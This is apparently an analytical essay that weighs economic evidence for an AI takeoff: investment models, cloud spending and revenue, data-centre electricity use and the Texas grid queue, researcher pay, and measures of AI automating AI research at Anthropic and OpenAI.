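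The second part converts computing power, adjusted for better software, into the share of tasks that AI can do. Each tenfold increase in computing power adds the same number of percentage points to that share. If AI could do 10% of tasks today and needed 100,000 times as much computing power to do all of them, every tenfold increase would add 18 points. The third part calculates output from AI, human workers and other capital. The default elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6, so the tasks that AI can't yet do limit how much the automated tasks can raise output.

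In the model, a single planner decides how much the world consumes and how much it invests in chips, research and other capital. The planner aims to maximise the discounted value of consumption, not profit. Expanding too fast carries extra costs. Users can change these costs, the returns to research, the computing power full automation requires and the weight the planner gives to the future.

With the default inputs, the best level of AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) explains that the figure is so large because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would let AI earn much of that. Bringing full automation forward by one year might be worth roughly $50 trillion, so a 50% chance of doing so would justify spending $25 trillion. The four companies' plans for 2026 come to $725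 billion, which is enormous by ordinary standards but only about 0.7% of world output. By the same reasoning, a 1.5% chance would justify that spending, so the companies could make these plans without thinking a takeoff is likely.

GATE assumes that enough computing power will eventually automate every task. Users can make the planner uncertain about this, but full automation still happens in the end. The model can therefore be used to estimate how much would be worth spending if a takeoff were coming, but not to predict whether one is. If the planner assigns a 50% chance to automation stopping at 30% of tasks, and also ignores most of the wider benefits of research, investment falls to about 15% of world output.

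The planner is a poor stand-in for a company because it counts every benefit to consumers. A company counts only what customers pay, and competition between AI companies would push their prices down towards cost. Epoch AI's optional correction for this reduces the benefits the planner expects from research but not the return on chips, which may be why Potlogea and Ho found that the correction alone barely changes initial investment.

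The model also treats physical and cognitive tasks alike, so adding chips eventually automates even physical work such as plumbing. A version that included robots would probably justify less initial spending on chips. AI researchers make the opposite criticism, that the model's assumptions about AI improving itself are too conservative. The model also leaves out any effect of AI on technology in general.

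Potlogea and Ho take the gap between $25 trillion and actual spending as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. They concede that investors may see obstacles that the model omits, which seems to me the better explanation.

The supply of chips is an obvious constraint. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, sold $107.6 billion of data-centre products. At that rate, $25 trillion would buy almost sixty years of its data-centre output.

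### Productivity inferred from the spending

Wachter and Wachter work in the opposite direction. Their study, which the National Bureau of Economic Research circulated as working paper 35290 in June 2026, starts from what companies are spending and asks how productive AI must be for the spending to make sense. They assume that productivity in the AI sector jumped before 2024 and that companies then bought enough capital to take advantage of it. The size of the jump is

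m = (I/K + 1 − d) ÷ (1 + 3d)

where I is the five companies' capex from 2024 to 2027 ($2,452 billion), K is the capital they had before ($620 billion) and d is the 25% of it that wears out each year. In the first year the companies enlarge their capital from K to m × K and replace what has worn out. In the other three years they replace a quarter of the larger stock. With these numbers m is about 2.7.

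The 2.7-fold jump in productivity occurs only in the AI sector, which previously produced about 3% of the economy's output. Once the companies have installed all the new capital, the sector's output is also 2.7 times as large, which makes the whole economy about 5% larger.

To get from spending to productivity, the paper assumes that the last dollar invested has a net present value of zero, meaning that the income it will bring, discounted for time and risk, exactly equals its cost. If companies expect to do better than break even, the jump must be larger than 2.7. If the true jump is smaller, the investment loses money. The 2.7 figure is therefore a minimum only if managers are right about AI. The assumption excludes the possibility that the investment will disappoint, as Wachter and Wachter recognise when they warn that the spending may reflect a bubble.

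They also consider a race in which each company spends as if it will win most of the market. For individual companies, the factor ranges from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle, so each would need a large jump even if it expected to be the only survivor. If several companies expect to be the only survivor, most of them will be wrong.

Three quarters of the $2,452 billion was still a forecast when the paper appeared. That included $1,090 billion for 2027, a year for which no company had given formal guidance. Applying the same method to 2024–2026 alone gives a factor of about 2.0.

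The paper's more dramatic scenarios depend on further jumps of the same size in 2029 and 2030. One more jump would make the economy about 20% larger by 2030 than it would be without AI, and two would make it 58% larger. The paper gives each jump a 50% probability to represent maximum uncertainty, and this figure doesn't come from the spending data. The spending itself implies only the extra 5%, or about 0.8 percentage points of growth a year. All of today's investment could therefore pay for itself without a takeoff.

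### Railways and telecoms

Telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5% of US GDP in the late 1990s, according to Wachter and Wachter. AI investment was just below that in 2025 and is well above it in 2026. British railway investment reached about 7% of GDP in 1847, by the usual estimates.

British railway shares lost roughly two-thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850, while the network nearly tripled in length. In the United States, telecom companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than customers needed, and two of the largest, Global Crossing and WorldCom, went bankrupt in 2002. Neither boom led to a takeoff. Wachter and Wachter consider the American railway era the closest parallel to AI. US output per person grew 2.8-fold between 1850 and 1910, or about 1.7% a year.

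Railways and cables last for decades, so they could be built well before customers arrived, but chips have much shorter useful lives. Alphabet expects its servers and networking equipment to last six years, and Wachter and Wachter assume four. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet put about 65% of its technical infrastructure spending into such equipment and 35% into data centres, which have useful lives of seven to forty years. If demand arrived ten years late, the buildings might still be useful, but the equipment that took most of the spending would be past its useful life.

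### Demand for the installed chips

Idle data centres would be strong evidence of a disappointing boom. Cloud companies do not publish how much of their equipment is in use, but indirect evidence suggests a shortage. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Alphabet has more demand for its data centres than it can meet, and that its cloud revenue rose by 103% in a year to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Amazon's cloud revenue rose by 39% to $46 billion. Microsoft lowered its planned capital spending in October because other companies were late in delivering capacity.

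Orders have grown faster than revenue. Google Cloud's backlog rose from $155 billion in the third quarter of 2025 (S&P Global, 2025) to nearly $460 billion half a year later (Particle.news, *Big Tech Posts AI-Fueled Beats as Capex Plans Swell to $725 Billion*).

Heavy use of AI chips is only weak evidence of a takeoff, because chips are almost as likely to be busy in a boom that has not yet ended. Companies use many of them to train models that may not attract customers, and use others to run products that lose money. Meta, for example, says its AI model Muse takes a great deal of computing power to run, and expects it to become profitable only after large gains in efficiency.

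The rental price of older chips is a better test because it shows what someone will pay for computing power today. Suppose a company pays $35,000 for a chip and its share of a server, and rents it out for 7,000 hours a year. If the company earns $2 an hour after running costs, it recovers its money in two and a half years. At 50 cents an hour, it needs ten years, and the chip will probably not last that long.

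Rents can also fall when demand is strong. If a new chip does twice the work for the same price, the rent on an old one should fall by about half. A much larger fall would suggest too much capacity. Rents that held up after a large increase in supply would be evidence for a takeoff, but high rents during a shortage fit either hypothesis.

There is little public evidence on chip rents. Soto and colleagues' indicators include the purchase cost of chips but not rents. Wachter and Wachter report that SpaceX's May 2026 prospectus used a rate of $3.33 per chip-hour, but a single rate can't show how quickly older chips lose value.

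### Revenue against depreciation

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its accounts in October 2026 before a planned share sale. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times as much as a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Revenue in all of 2025 was $4.6 billion. In such filings, annual accounts are audited but half-year accounts normally are not. The only figure for the third quarter is $16.8 billion, reported by Bloomberg, which is 45% more than in the second quarter.

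OpenAI's numbers are less certain because Axios relied on unnamed sources in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026). Annual recurring revenue is also a projection from recent sales, so for a growing company it can be far above actual revenue over the past year.

Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year is a poor measure of whether AI is profitable, because $72.4 billion of it came from a rise in the value of notes that investors can exchange for shares. Its operating loss was $693 million, and in the second quarter it made its first operating profit, of nearly $1 billion. Its spending on computing fell from 201% of revenue to 55% within a year, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*.

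The figures in Wachter and Wachter imply that the five companies will add about $1,050 billion to their capital by the end of 2027. At 25% depreciation and a required return of 15%, the new equipment has to earn roughly $420 billion a year after wages, electricity and other running costs. Depreciation is about $260 billion of that, but it falls to $175 billion if the equipment lasts six years. Reported profits therefore depend heavily on how long a company expects its chips to last.

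Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue and the reported figure for OpenAI total about $137 billion a year. If both companies spent 55% of that on computing, they would pay about $75 billion. Comparing this with the investment in chips and data centres is unfair to the companies investing, because chips also bring in revenue from advertising, search and other cloud customers, and much of the equipment is still to come. But the gap is wide enough that the investment depends on several more years of very fast growth. Growth of 45% a quarter would more than quadruple revenue in a year and close most of the gap. If revenue levelled off near today's level, that would be hard to reconcile with takeoff.

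### Borrowed money and connected buyers

Until recently the four largest companies could pay for their data centres out of profits. In the year to September 2026 they had $62 billion left after capital spending, down from $209 billion a year earlier, and Alphabet, Amazon and Meta spent more than they took in during the third quarter. LaC News24 reports that the four companies and Oracle sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares, and Meta up to $95 billion.

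In a takeoff, companies would borrow because they would have more profitable projects than their existing businesses could pay for, so borrowing alone does not suggest a boom. Debt matters more for what happens if the investment disappoints. A company that invests its own profits can build less, while one with fixed debt payments may have to sell its equipment cheaply or default.

Sales between connected companies are a more serious problem for interpreting the figures. If a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI developer that spends the money on the cloud company's services, the cloud company reports $10 billion of revenue although no outside customer has paid for anything. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power and resell its models. Microsoft also sells Anthropic computing power, so adding Microsoft's AI revenue to Anthropic's would count some money twice.

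Anthropic's accounts suggest that money from customers has paid for most of its computing so far. It has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Nearly 12,000 organisations each spend at least $100,000 a year with it, which is evidence that its sales are not purely circular and that its customers are not only experimenting.

Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, puts Anthropic's commitments to future purchases at $441 billion. The New York Times counts up to $807 billion, including agreements whose final cost depends on conditions such as how much capacity suppliers deliver. These commitments support cloud companies' order backlogs, so slower growth at Anthropic would hurt several companies at once.

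Some smaller companies buy chips and rent them to the large cloud companies, which rent them to AI developers. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia's sales to the largest cloud companies rose by 71% from a year earlier, while its sales to smaller AI clouds and other businesses rose by 195%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Much of the new demand therefore comes from companies without the profits of Amazon or Microsoft, and some of it depends on the same final customers as the large cloud companies do.

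### More chips or dearer chips

When Amazon raised its planned investment for 2026 from $200 billion to $220 billion, it cited the rising cost of memory. If memory prices explain the whole increase, Amazon is paying 10% more for the same capacity. Two Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, supply about 70% of the world's main type of computer memory, so Soto and colleagues use Korean export prices to track its cost.

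To secure its own supply, Nvidia raised its commitments to suppliers from $119 billion to $390 billion in two quarters. It attributed the latest increase mainly to multi-year memory contracts. Nvidia keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after the direct cost of its products, so a large part of the spending counted as AI investment is profit for a supplier whose customers have few alternatives.

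High prices and high spending are as consistent with a boom as with a takeoff. But a takeoff also requires computing power to keep growing, and spending is a poor measure of that growth. Wachter and Wachter assume that data centres cost $12.5 billion per gigawatt of electrical capacity, but cite another estimate as high as $40 billion. $730 billion would pay for 58 gigawatts at the lower cost, but only 18 at the higher cost.

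## Energy use and power supply

Electricity use is a useful check on investment figures because higher chip prices raise spending but not power use, and chips use much power only once they are installed and in use. A takeoff should raise energy use in two stages. Data centres would first need more electricity to run more AI systems. If those systems then operated mines, factories and robots, the physical economy would need more energy too.

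The figures are in gigawatts (GW), which measure power at one moment, or terawatt-hours (TWh), which measure energy used over a period. A data centre that draws 1 GW all year uses 8.76 TWh.

### Electricity for computing

Data centres used about 415 TWh in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, according to Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver*. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency puts the 2025 figure at 485 TWh. That is 17% more than in 2024, and consumption at AI-focused data centres rose by 50% over the same period.

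The IEA's projection of data centre electricity use in 2030 has hardly changed despite the surge in investment. It was 945 TWh in April 2025 and 950 TWh in the later update. The *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, projects 1,000 TWh, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Reaching 950 TWh would require growth of about 14% a year from 2025 and bring data centres to around 3% of world electricity demand.

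An investment boom could easily produce growth at that rate without a takeoff. Data centres' electricity use had already grown by 12% a year over the five years to 2024, and more than half of that period came before ChatGPT's release. The projected increase averages 93 TWh a year, which adds only about 0.3 percentage points to annual growth in the world's electricity use.

The projection is also a poor measure of how much computing customers would like to buy, because the IEA lowers it to allow for shortages of memory, chip packaging, power equipment and grid connections. If electricity use by AI-focused data centres kept growing by 50% a year, it would be 7.6 times as high in 2030 as in 2025, but the IEA expects it to triple. A takeoff that began before 2030 would face the same shortages, so consumption near 950 TWh would be only weak evidence against one.

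Some construction is much faster than these totals suggest. The IEA tracks 93 purpose-built AI data centres, whose estimated capacity grew tenfold in two years to 17 GW in September 2026. Four more years at that pace would take them to 1,700 GW, and running them continuously would use almost half as much electricity as the world generated in 2025. Construction will therefore have to slow fairly soon unless the power industry grows far faster than it ever has. The companies' current plans would bring these sites to about 50 GW in total.

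### Why efficiency can hide growth in computing

The electricity used by computing is the number of computations multiplied by the energy each one takes. Nordhaus points out that energy per computation has fallen about as fast as computers have improved. If a new machine uses the same power as the one it replaces but does twice as many calculations a second, computing doubles and electricity use doesn't change. This is how computing could grow enormously for decades and still use less than 2% of the world's electricity.

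With AI the offset is even larger. According to the IEA, the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If AI-focused data centres did only one unchanging kind of task, 50% more electricity would power at least fifteen times as many tasks. But people have also moved on to video generation and agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own), which can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query. The rise in electricity use could therefore correspond to many different increases in useful work.

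Computing can use more electricity in total even as it becomes more efficient, because people use more of it when it is cheaper. If energy per task halves and people respond by running three times as many tasks, electricity use rises by half.

A very large AI workforce might need surprisingly little power. A recent AI chip uses about a kilowatt and can perform at least 10^15 operations a second, the rate Erdil and Besiroglu attribute to the human brain. A hundred million such chips running continuously would use 876 TWh a year, not counting cooling. That is less than the IEA expects all data centres to use in 2030. A full-time employee works perhaps 2,000 of the year's 8,760 hours, so the chips would work as many hours as more than 400 million full-time employees.

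But if software needed a hundred times as much computation as the brain, the same workforce would require nearly three times the world's present electricity generation. Depending on how much computation the software needs, replacing a large part of the world's office work could barely affect electricity statistics or be impossible with today's power stations. Normal electricity use is therefore poor evidence against the early stage of a takeoff.

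### Generation, fuel, equipment and prices

Electricity generation is the most reliable available measure. Power companies meter it, statistical agencies publish it regularly, and nobody can generate it speculatively and leave it unused for long. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tests generation rather than capacity for its tracker, and saw a slight uptick in July 2026.

A slight rise in electricity demand could have many causes besides AI. Factories are installing electric motors, and households are buying air conditioners, heat pumps and electric cars. Electricity demand has grown faster than the world economy since 2019, according to Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* (2026). Data centres accounted for only about a twelfth of the increase in world demand in 2025.

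Primary energy, the energy in fuels and other sources before conversion, covers more than electricity does. It includes the coal a steelworks burns and the diesel a mine uses, so it could reveal industrial growth that electricity figures miss. But a coal-fired power station loses more than half of its fuel's energy as heat, so replacing it with a solar farm can lower measured primary energy even when customers receive just as much electricity. The figures for 2026 are especially hard to interpret because the Iran war cut off the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's traded oil (Boston 25 News, *There is no going back 'to the way it was before'*).

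Capacity measures what power stations could produce at full output. The IEA's director, Fatih Birol, expects the world to add about 12,000 GW over the next ten years, compared with 5,000 GW over the previous ten, according to Infobae's *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026). Much of the new capacity will be solar. A gigawatt of solar panels generates perhaps 1.5 TWh a year, whereas a nuclear reactor of the same capacity generates nearly 8, so capacity can double while generation rises much less. Data centres with their own gas generators further inflate capacity relative to generation. The IEA calculates that, to make their supply reliable, they have to install 30% to 70% more capacity than they need.

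Equipment orders are an earlier indicator. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025. Orders are better evidence than announcements because buyers have to commit money, but they still reflect what buyers expect. Demand for equipment also comes from outside data centres, since turbines replace old coal plants and every new solar farm or large charging station needs transformers. When waiting lists are long, some customers order early or order more than they need. The IEA checked satellite images of American data-centre projects that plan to generate their own power from gas, and found that only about a fifth had started clearing land or building.

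Wholesale electricity prices are an unreliable sign of an AI takeoff because the same increase in demand can raise them or leave them flat. They depend largely on the running cost of the most expensive power station in use, so a new data centre hardly affects them when cheap stations have spare capacity, but can raise them a lot when those stations are already at full output. Prices also rise with fuel costs, which the 2026 oil and gas shock increased for reasons unrelated to AI. Household bills are even less reliable. A data centre that shares the fixed cost of an underused grid can lower its neighbours' bills, while one that requires new power lines may raise them, depending on how regulators divide the cost.

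### The Texas connection queue

Requests to connect to the grid produce the most striking numbers but are the least reliable measure. A request costs little compared with a data centre, and a place in the queue can be valuable. Suppose a developer wants one 500-megawatt site but applies in four places, asking for 750 megawatts in each to leave room for expansion. The queue grows by 3,000 megawatts, six times what the developer plans to build.

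In August 2026 the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the state's main grid, had more than 1,800 projects waiting to connect, about 90% of them data centres. They had requested over 474 GW, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. The grid's record peak demand is a little over 90 GW. If the projects drew 474 GW all year, they would use about 4,150 TWh, more than four times what the IEA expects all the world's data centres to use in 2030. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the state's utility commission, had said in June that much of this demand would never come to Texas.

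On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data-centre request in the Texas interconnection queue and threatened to deny grid access to companies that withheld information (Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). ERCOT paused Batch Zero, its first group study of large customers, and stopped approving large data centres for connection.

ERCOT had already begun to filter the queue. To enter the study, most applicants had to post security of $50,000 per megawatt by 24 July, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). That is $25 million for a 500-megawatt site, but only 0.4% of the construction cost, even using the lower of Wachter and Wachter's two figures. In September ERCOT published a provisional sorting of the queue.

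| ERCOT's classification | Projects | Power requested |
|---|---|---|
| Top tier ("base load") | 204 | 66.4 GW |
| Second tier ("studied load") | 158 | 127.9 GW |
| Excluded from the study | 373 | 302.2 GW |

The top tier contains 13% of the power in the table, and even that is probably more than Texas will connect by 2030. At full power, its 66.4 GW would use about 580 TWh a year, more than the IEA expects data centres worldwide to add by then. According to KERA News' *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026), ERCOT still had to verify that the projects it had let in were ready to build, for example by checking deeds, leases and permits.

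By 3 December, 95% of the projects in the audit had answered ERCOT's questions. ERCOT had asked the developers of more than 400 projects for permission to publish their individual answers, but the developers of only six had said they were willing, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). Outsiders may therefore learn the corrected total but be unable to check it. ERCOT planned to finish the audit by 10 December and present it to the commission on 17 December. In mid-November the state had resumed issuing environmental permits to data centres, after a separate halt in September. However, National Law Review found no public notice by 28 November that the pause on grid connections had ended.

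Rule changes will now affect the numbers as much as changes in demand. The commission's staff have proposed a standard contract under which large customers would pay the full cost of their connection facilities and a minimum bill based on the peak power they contract for. Developers would then have good reason to withdraw speculative requests, and the queue could shrink sharply while demand for AI kept growing. The governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a moratorium on data centres. Companies may respond by building elsewhere or generating their own power, since the present pause covers neither self-powered sites nor parts of Texas outside ERCOT's grid, according to Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026). A fall in Texan connections in 2027 would therefore be weak evidence that the AI boom was ending.

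### Energy for an expanding physical economy

Data centres could multiply for years while factories and transport used energy much as before. Faster growth in energy use outside data centres would come later and be much stronger evidence of a takeoff, because an investment boom confined to computing would not cause it.

The IEA estimates that faster economic growth due to AI would raise world energy demand in 2035 by only 1% to 4%. It expects most of the extra growth to come from knowledge-intensive services in rich countries, which need little energy per dollar of output. The estimate is reasonable for ordinary growth with useful AI, but in an industrial explosion the growth would be in mining, metals, construction and manufacturing, which need far more energy per dollar.

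Suppose output grew by 30% a year and the energy needed per unit of output fell by 5% a year, a much faster decline than usual. Energy use would then grow by 23.5% a year and double in a little over three years. The table compares that growth with past periods of fast electrification, using approximate growth rates from national and international statistics.

| Electricity generation | Growth per year | Doubling time |
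|---|---|---|
| United States, 1902–1929 | 12% | 6 years |
| United States, 1950–1973 | 8% | 9 years |
| China, 2000–2010 | 12% | 6 years |
| World, 1950–1973 | 8% | 9 years |
| World demand, IEA forecast for 2026–2027 | 3.7% | 19 years |
| Takeoff example, if electricity grows with all energy | 23.5% | 3.3 years |

A doubling of world electricity generation in ten years would be remarkable today, but it happened after the Second World War without AI. A doubling in less than five years, or growth of about 15% a year, would be hard to explain without a takeoff. Individual countries have come close to that rate while industrialising from a low level, but the world already generates more than 32,000 TWh a year. The increase would be evidence that the physical economy was expanding only if most of the added electricity was used outside data centres.

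Replacing fuel with electricity can explain some very fast growth in electricity use, but not indefinitely. At the COP31 climate conference in November 2026, governments discussed raising electricity's share of the energy consumers use from 23% to 35% by 2035, according to Infobae. Reaching 35% would raise electricity use by about half, or 4% a year over ten years, even if total energy use stayed the same. If electricity replaced every other form of energy, its use could grow only a little more than fourfold, or about two doublings. The limit is actually lower because electric motors waste less energy than engines. A third doubling would require the world to use more energy in total.

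## Pay for AI researchers and the automation of AI research

If a takeoff began with AI systems doing AI research, energy use and most national statistics would look normal at first, but pay for AI researchers might not. 80,000 Hours estimates that fewer than 10,000 people work on frontier AI, and companies bid against one another for the best of them. The bids depend on how much each company thinks the next advance is worth.

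Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on computing for research, and one researcher's idea gets 2% more out of that computing. The idea is worth $200 million a year, and more if the improved system also helps to find the next improvement. A company that expected each advance to make the next one bigger would bid very high for the few people who could produce the first.

### Reported offers and confirmed pay

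The best-known offers came in the summer of 2025, when Meta was hiring for a new AI laboratory. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta had offered some of his employees signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, replied that only a few senior people had received offers of that size and that these were not simple signing bonuses. The New York Times reported that Meta had doubled its offer to Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, to about $250 million over four years, and that he had accepted. The Wall Street Journal described an offer to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, that could have reached $1.5 billion over six years. Meta called that description inaccurate.

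Such packages consist largely of shares, so their value depends on the share price and on how long the researcher stays. Official records show much smaller amounts, partly because they usually leave out the shares. American employers must state a salary when they apply to hire a foreign worker, and Thinking Machines Lab's applications from early 2025 listed base salaries of $450,000 to $500,000, according to Business Insider. Full pay is rarely public, but OpenAI's tax return for 2016, when it was still a non-profit, lists $1.9 million for its research director, Ilya Sutskever. Deitke will earn more than thirty times as much per year if his package pays out as reported.

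### What else moves researchers' pay

Pay can reach these levels without any feedback loop. In the example above, the idea is worth $200 million because the computing budget is $10 billion. If the budget doubles, so does the value of the idea. Researchers' pay should therefore rise with investment in chips and data centres, whether or not that investment is wise, so treating the two as separate evidence of a takeoff counts much of the same evidence twice.

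Rivalry can push pay even higher. Suppose two companies compete for a market worth $100 billion in profit, and hiring one researcher raises a company's chance of winning it by one percentage point. Either company could justify paying her up to $1 billion, even though the total profit is the same whichever company wins. Their bids would be evidence of how much they want to win, but not of whether AI progress is speeding up.

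Successful automation of AI research could raise researchers' pay early in a takeoff but would eventually lower it. While AI writes the code and people choose the experiments, good judgement about experiments is scarce, so companies pay more for it. Once AI chooses experiments as well as the best researchers do, companies have little reason to pay anyone $60 million a year. Pay would also fall at the end of an investment boom, but companies would then be cutting their computing budgets too. Falling pay alongside growing research budgets and steady technical progress would be much better evidence of automation than high pay is now.

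### How AI research could speed itself up

The feedback loop from better AI systems to better AI research weakens as good ideas get harder to find. It also needs chips, because researchers have to test ideas in experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI devoted 10% of its research computing in 2024 to final training runs and the rest to experiments. If AI systems propose ten times as many experiments but the chips can't run any more than before, the extra proposals help only by giving researchers more to choose from.

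The paper reduces the question to three numbers. Progress accelerates by itself, without any growth in staff or chips, when

r × e × c > 1

The return to research, r, is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. Algorithms are twice as efficient if they need half as much computing to reach the same capability. The paper measures capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. One more point increases research effort by a proportion e, and AI systems gain c points when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient.

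Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1, because efficiency, staff and computing for experiments have each roughly tripled every year. They estimate c at 6.5. The product then exceeds 1 only if e is above 1 ÷ 6.5, so each extra point must raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to reach that threshold, switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

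Their rough estimate of the actual increase is 9% a point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies disagreed on whether AI helped engineers at all. By spring 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which works out to 9% for each of the 16 points, compounded. The product of the three numbers is about 0.56. A loop of that strength magnifies progress but cannot keep it accelerating. An improvement of 10% leads to a further 5.6%, then to about 3%, and the total levels off near 23%.

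The 9% is an average over more than a year. According to the paper, the response should keep rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a 2026 note for METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

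The result is sensitive to r. The paper lists estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. At tenfold, with research inputs still tripling, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7%, so a response of 9% would be enough. But 9% is probably much too high. It would be right only if research effort rose as much as people's productivity, and research also needs chips. If people account for a third of the effort, roughly their share of the cost of developing a model, making them four times as productive multiplies total effort by only the cube root of 4, or 1.6. That is about 3% a point, well below even the 7% threshold.

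An acceleration could also stop early or remain limited to AI research. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most become twice as fast. AI systems improve most easily at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics. Cunningham and colleagues think self-sustaining acceleration in such tasks is more likely in the near term than in the broader abilities that would raise economic output.

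Revenue from more capable AI might help sustain the loop by paying for more chips and data. The paper gives a longer condition that includes this effect, but it requires five more elasticities, and there is little direct evidence on how much a gain in capability adds to output.

### Anthropic's measurements

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale, which Epoch AI devised. It runs from level 0, where AI has no involvement, to level 5, where AI works without human involvement. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and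 none was at level 5.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's internal documents and messages and sorted them into 542 categories at various levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model graded the level of automation, so Anthropic is relying on its own product to judge how much work that product does.

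A task counts towards the 26% only once it reaches level 4, so a modest improvement in Claude can add many tasks at once if they were all just below that level. The index also does not measure speed. If the 26% were a share of working time and that time fell to zero, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74), provided everything else took as long as before.

Several other figures are more direct evidence of speed. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's count of the code its engineers add to its software, the survey behind the fourfold gain, and a METR survey of technical workers at many organisations. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its August Risk Report, judged that AI had made its research significantly faster, but less than twice as fast.

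| Measure | Increase |
|---|---|
| Code added per Anthropic engineer per day, 2024 to mid-2026 | About 8 times |
| Productivity that Anthropic staff reported | About 4 times |
| Productivity that technical workers reported to METR | 1.4 to 2 times |
| Overall speed of Anthropic's research, in its own judgement | Less than 2 times |

Anthropic's figures are smaller the more directly they measure research progress. Part of the reason is that people still have to check the code, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* adds that people use AI for low-value tasks they would otherwise have skipped, which makes them feel more productive than they are.

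Even the judgement in the last row may be based on little evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees when it concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace its entry-level researchers.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern". *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge the results. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and excluded tasks with unclear outcomes.

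Before June, agents at OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer hours in total than its human staff worked. In mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. These figures count running time, and an hour of an agent's work may be worth much more or much less than an hour of a researcher's. The median researcher by agent usage used over $600 of AI services a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Willison (2026) notes that this figure was about $150 in June and guesses that it jumped when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

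The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputes that such figures point to self-improvement. In *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog*, he argues that Anthropic has demonstrated only faster coding under human control. OpenAI's data partly undercut his argument, since its agents increasingly monitor training runs and solve technical problems as well as write code. But high-level planning is still a minimal part of their output, which supports his view that people direct the work. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures.

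### A higher level or a faster rate

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, objects in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026) that the level of AI capability has risen but the rate of progress has not. In a self-sustaining acceleration, each year's gain should be larger than the last. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index partly support him. The best score rose from 150 in August 2025, with GPT-5, to 167 in September 2026, with GPT-6 Astra. That is about 16 points a year, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year for the trend since September 2024. The difference is too small to show an acceleration.

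Todd recounts in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch AI dates the start of an earlier acceleration in AI progress to early 2024. AI systems did little AI research at that time, so something else probably caused it. Todd considers an upward bend in benchmark results the clearest signal of an acceleration. He thinks AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress a lot.

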